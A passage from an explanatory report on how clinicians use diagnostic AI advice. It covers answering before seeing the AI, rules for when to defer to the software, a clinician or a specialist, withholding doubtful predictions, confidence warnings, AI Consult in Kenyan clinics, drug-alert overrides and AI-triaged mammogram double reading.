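In both experiments, people who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion were no more accurate in the end than people who saw it first. For lay people, the difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be more than 3 points. For doctors, it could be anywhere from about 5 points in one direction to 9 in the other.

Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The proportion who met the definition rose by about 8 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model. This comparison is fairer than the one between doctors and students because random assignment should have made the two groups equally skilled.

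Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for asking doctors to answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, goes further and claims that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The accuracy results don't support such a strong conclusion. Answering first may have prevented too few errors to affect people's overall scores, or it may have led them to reject as much good advice as bad.

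The experiment is also a useful test of whether committing to an answer makes doctors stick to it when it is wrong. Nearly nine in ten of the doctors' first choices were wrong, so sticking to them could have done a lot of harm. Yet the doctors who committed to an answer first did about as well in the end as the others.

Doctors in this study seem to have relied too little on the AI. They would have been right more than twice as often if they had put its suggestion first. With its help, they included the correct diagnosis in their top three about 60% of the time, which suggests that many listed the AI's answer below their own. Doctors who had the patient's history and could examine the skin might have had better reason to do so.

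### If friction sends the doctor for help

The arithmetic above assumes that the GP uses her own answer. If she instead uses the interruption to look something up or ring a dermatologist, her weakness on unfamiliar cases matters much less. Suppose the dermatologist is right 90% of the time. If friction leads the GP to ask about ten patients, she gains one correct diagnosis whichever ten they are, because the dermatologist is more accurate than the software on all of them.

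She could also ask about only some of the ten. If six patients were familiar and four were not, she could rely on her own judgment for the six and still do better overall if she rang about at least three of the four.

This is a good reason to use friction even with doctors who judge themselves poorly. Monteiro's experiment doesn't count against it, because the residents couldn't look anything up. Royce and colleagues describe a programme that added lessons on bias to peer review of diagnostic errors. Doctors there later requested more consultations for difficult cases. But the lessons came during reviews of past cases, and more consultations don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

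Other evidence is less encouraging. Answering first didn't help the doctors in Everett's study, even though they could look things up. The American internists didn't seek more second opinions on harder vignettes.

Time pressure may also make doctors more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research suggesting that physicians under heavy mental load are more likely to do so. A GP who is running 40 minutes late may therefore respond to an interruption by keeping her first answer or clicking to accept the software's. The interruption would probably lead her to seek help more often if the screen let her forward the photograph to a dermatologist in one step.

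### The trial nobody seems to have run

No trial found so far has measured how well clinicians judge their own limits and then randomly assigned them to work with or without friction. The idea that friction helps clinicians who judge their limits well and harms those who don't is therefore based on arithmetic and on studies of related questions.

Xu and colleagues came close to testing whether the effect of answering first depends on doctors' self-judgement. They randomised who answered first and recorded everyone's confidence at each step. Without AI, doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). But the main results don't show whether answering first helped doctors with better self-judgement more than the others.

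To answer the question, a trial would need to measure each doctor's self-judgement on one set of cases and then test friction on another, much as Caplin and colleagues did with their photographs. It should include both sound and flawed advice, and let doctors consult references and colleagues as they do at work.

Such a trial would also have to be large. Everett's trial, with 70 doctors, could detect a 10-point effect. Researchers would need roughly four times as many doctors, or about 280, to detect a 10-point difference in effect between those who judge their limits well and those who judge them poorly.

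## Can the system decide when a clinician needs help?

If researchers can measure where a doctor tends to go wrong, the software could use those measurements to decide which of her patients need a second opinion. She would then no longer have to notice her own doubtful cases. This requires good estimates, and the software's estimates of its own limits can also be wrong.

### The rule for deferral

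To build such a system, developers gather past cases for which they know the correct answer, the software's answer and the answer the clinician gave without help. From these they estimate two chances for each new case, and the system relies on the software when

P(software is right on this case) > P(clinician is right on this case)

The system relies on the software when the software is more likely than the clinician to be right, and otherwise leaves the case to the clinician. The clinician can still take part in the decision when the system relies on the software. For example, the system could show the software's answer prominently, or interrupt a clinician who has chosen a different one. When the clinician is more likely to be right, the system could hide the software's answer or ask for the clinician's answer first.

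If some errors are worse than others, the system should compare expected harm instead:

expected harm = chance of a miss × harm of a miss + chance of a false alarm × harm of a false alarm

Suppose ten of every 100 patches that look like the one on the patient's calf are melanomas. The GP misses six of them and raises four false alarms, so she is right 90% of the time. The software misses one and raises 14 false alarms, so it is right 85% of the time. If a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, her errors are as bad as 64 unnecessary referrals and the software's are as bad as 24. The system should rely on the software for these patches even though the software makes more mistakes.

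The estimates also have to vary from case to case. The invented GP with 60 familiar and 40 unfamiliar patients is right about 70% of them overall, and her software is right about 80%. A system that knew only those two averages would hand every patient to the software and get 80 right. To reach 86, it would have to recognise which patients are unfamiliar to her. (The AI in Fügener and colleagues' experiment managed with one average figure for people because its own chance of being right varied so much between pictures.)

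A system can detect a large difference in accuracy from a small number of cases. If the GP got eight of 20 unfamiliar cases right, her true accuracy on them would probably lie between 19% and 64%, well below the software's 80%. The system would need about 500 cases to tell reliably that a doctor is right 75% of the time rather than 80%, but wrongly choosing that doctor over the software would lose only five correct diagnoses in 100.

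Getting the right kind of data is harder. The clinician must answer before seeing the software's advice, which a commit-first design can ensure, and someone must later establish the true diagnosis. The system would get as little information as the GP does about patients she sent home with undiagnosed cancer, and its estimates would go out of date if her skills changed.

### Estimating one person's chance of being right

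In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) found a way to estimate a person's accuracy without following up all of her decisions. They used her answers on practice cases to build a simple model of how she decides, then applied the model to similar cases with known answers and counted how often it was right.

The software might learn from practice images that the GP calls a brown patch a keratosis whenever its surface looks waxy. It could then apply that rule to a library of photographs with biopsy results. If the rule gave the right answer for 65% of the images resembling her patient's, the system would estimate her chance of being right at 65%.

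Ma and colleagues tested the method on 293 people who predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One version of the system showed the person's and the AI's chances of being right. A second asked for the person's answer first when the person was more likely than the AI to be right, and otherwise showed the AI's recommendation immediately. A third left out the recommendation when the person was more likely to be right. People using these versions relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

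The census records contained only a few facts about each person, and the computer had all of them. A GP can get information that isn't in the photograph by feeling the patch and asking whether it has changed since the summer. A model given only the photograph will estimate her accuracy wrongly when that information matters, and it can't identify those cases.

### Withholding advice that is probably wrong

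The simplest use of the rule, called selective prediction, is to hide advice when the software is likely to be wrong. Simulations of it usually assume that a clinician who receives no advice will decide as she would have without the software. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. Most were senior doctors, and some were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

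Each clinician saw nine patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions. The clinicians had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

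The results for the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong were as follows:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding bad advice removed most of the harm to diagnosis. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction tended to miss more diagnoses and treatments. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by about a third compared with no AI, a statistically significant increase.

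Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that a withheld prediction meant nothing either way. Alternatively, the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. A GP whose skin software returned "no opinion" might be slightly reassured, when it should make her more careful.

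The AI probably still helped overall. Of its 135 predictions, 107 were mostly right, and seeing those raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85%. Weighting the results for good and bad predictions by their numbers puts clinicians' overall accuracy at about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the bad ones withheld.

A working system would gain less, because the researchers picked the 28 bad predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses. The AI was right about only 10% of them. Real software would have to find its mistakes without knowing the diagnoses, and if it also hid good predictions, clinicians would lose part of the five points they had gained from good advice.

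### Showing doubtful advice with a warning

A system can also show its advice and indicate how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June that follows up their earlier trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

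Doctors in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top of the panel and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the system set the light by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that figure and 100%, and green only if it reached 100%.

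Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In their earlier trial, planting errors in half of the recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points. The cues may therefore have recovered about half of that loss, though the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

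The treatment group always saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial whether the traffic light had any effect beyond that of the accuracy figure. The accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it can only change how much a doctor trusts the system overall. Only the traffic light could help her judge which recommendations to doubt.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average across vignettes with sound advice and vignettes with flawed advice. It could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the flawed half and no change on the sound half, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed half and a loss of five on the sound half. In a hospital whose software was wrong for one patient in ten, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by 2.5.

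Reassuring signals carry a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's answer included a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. If these rates apply whenever a doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right, a citation helps only when the model is right in more than about 57% of those disagreements. Other differences between the answers with and without citations could explain part of the effect. A signal that advice is reliable might be as persuasive as a citation when the advice is wrong.

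### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, checks the clinician's work. Its first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). In the current version, a language model checks the notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds nothing to act on, yellow if it has advice that the clinician may read, and red if there is a problem that the clinician must review before continuing.

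This design can catch mistakes that a clinician doesn't suspect. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a radio report, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own, thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

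AI Consult doesn't apply the full deferral rule because it has no estimate of how often Njeri is right. It looks for signs of a mistake in the notes, so it can't detect a mistake that left no sign there. If Njeri hadn't recorded the boy's heart rate, the tool would have had no evidence of a mistake.

OpenAI, which carried out the 2025 study with Penda, reports that across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in 30 of every 100 visits, those with it would make them in about 25.

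A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used the tool. It randomised officers at 16 clinics, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Six Kenyan family doctors who graded the notes found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, but the trial found no clear benefit to patients. WEMU reports a 23% fall in treatment failures, which include deaths and symptoms that didn't go away, but there were so few failures that the difference could easily be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, 14 times as many as this one had.

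The better grades may overstate the improvement in care because the graders saw only the clinicians' notes. AI Consult points out gaps in those notes, so clinicians using it may write fuller notes while giving much the same treatment. Njeri's case shows that a prompt can change what happens to a patient, but one case can't show how often. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

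### What happened with drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts doctors when it detects a possible mistake, and much of that experience is discouraging. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many of these overrides are sensible, but how many varies by type of alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that American clinicians overrode about half of 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about adjusting drugs to a patient's kidney function.

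Even a fairly accurate system will raise many false alarms if serious mistakes are rare. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 50 of 1,000 visits, and a hospital can choose between two settings for its software:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Sound visits flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Alerts that are justified | 30% | 61% |

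The sensitive setting flags 40 errors, and the strict setting flags 30. But if clinicians get used to false alarms and read only half of the sensitive setting's alerts, they will see 20 of the flagged errors, compared with 30 if they read every alert on the strict setting. One way to limit compulsory interruptions is to use red only for critical problems, as AI Consult does.

A hospital could instead stop doctors from overriding the alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tried this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can increase its effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to an alert that all but blocked them from ordering the two drugs together or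 to a comparison group.

As intended, clinicians dropped the order more often with the near-blocking alert, after 57% of alerts compared with 14% of the equivalent events in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

The four delays show the danger of making a doctor obey a system that has only part of the relevant information, though they don't show that the alert did more harm than good, because the trial didn't establish how much bleeding it prevented. The software could detect that two drugs interact, but it couldn't weigh that risk against a particular patient's need for both. In terms of the deferral rule, it acted as if it were equally likely to be right for every patient. AI Consult's red alerts are less risky in this respect because clinicians must review them but can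 still disagree.

### When the system is wrong about itself

Asking several models to check a recommendation works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of dangerous errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, that rate stays at 20%, no better than with one model.

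Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

In the traffic-light trial, GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. A model that misdiagnoses a patient may well rate its diagnosis highly for the same reason it made the mistake. The trial probably made this problem look smaller than it is, because the researchers planted the serious errors themselves. GPT-5.1 might have noticed a planted error more easily than one of its own. A trial that used only the model's own mistakes would be a harder and more realistic test.

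Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If two models give a recommendation a 100% chance of being right, the light turns red only if the third gives it less than 40%. If the third gives it 45%, the average is about 82% and the doctor sees orange, even though one model rated the recommendation more likely wrong than right.

The doctor and the software can also make the same mistake. If both misdiagnose a melanoma as a keratosis, an alert triggered by disagreement between them will not appear.

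Unfamiliar patients cause trouble for a different reason. The system estimates its accuracy from past cases, and few of those may resemble the current patient. For example, if developers tested the skin software on 2,000 images but only 20 showed dark skin, an overall accuracy of 90% would be a poor guide to its accuracy on dark skin. If the software got 16 of those 20 right, its true accuracy on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%. A system that ignored this uncertainty might overrule a GP whose judgment was more accurate.

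Developers can make the software defer to the GP when an image differs too much from its training images. But the GP may rarely have seen such a patient either. The deferral rule then selects the better of two poor answers, although the patient needs someone more skilled than either the GP or the software.

### Second readers and restricted privileges

The rule can include a third option. The system sends the case to a specialist when

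P(specialist is right) − the higher of the other two chances > the cost of asking

with the cost expressed on the same scale as the benefit of a correct diagnosis. If the GP is 40% likely to be right, the software 55% and a dermatologist 90%, asking is worthwhile unless the dermatologist's time costs more than a 35-point improvement in the chance of a correct diagnosis.

Many European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. Neither has to suspect that she has made a mistake, and the programme doesn't have to estimate how good she is. The drawback is that the second radiologist also reads thousands of mammograms that the first got right.

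*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 80,000 women that used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the equally large group with standard double reading, and radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, compared with 203 in the other.

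Radiologists in the AI group could also see the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so that help may explain more of the extra cancers detected than the choice of who got a second reader. Still, the trial is encouraging evidence that a system can direct scarce specialists to the riskier cases without reducing the number of cancers found.

Hospitals can also decide in advance which work a clinician may do alone. A surgeon needs permission, known as privileges, for particular operations, and a hospital can make that permission conditional on supervision or withdraw it. This relies on other people to judge her skill, not on her recognising a difficult case in the middle of an operation. American rules on mammography are cruder and require radiologists to interpret at least 960 examinations every two years. That excludes radiologists with very little recent practice, but it doesn't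 test how well the others read mammograms.

Suppose the invented GP's practice made her send all 40 of her unfamiliar patients to a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time. She would diagnose 54 of her 60 familiar patients correctly and the dermatologist 36 of the others. That makes 90 correct diagnoses, compared with 86 if she had handed exactly the right patients to her software. But 40 referrals for every 100 patients could overwhelm the local dermatology clinic, and some patients would wait longer for care. The GP would also lose the chance to improve at diagnosing those conditions.

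The practice would need to base its rule on what the clinician can see and what the patient can tell her, for example by requiring her to refer every brown patch that is new or has changed. That rule still applies when she feels sure of the diagnosis, whereas a rule to refer every melanoma does nothing for a patient whose melanoma she has mistaken for a keratosis.
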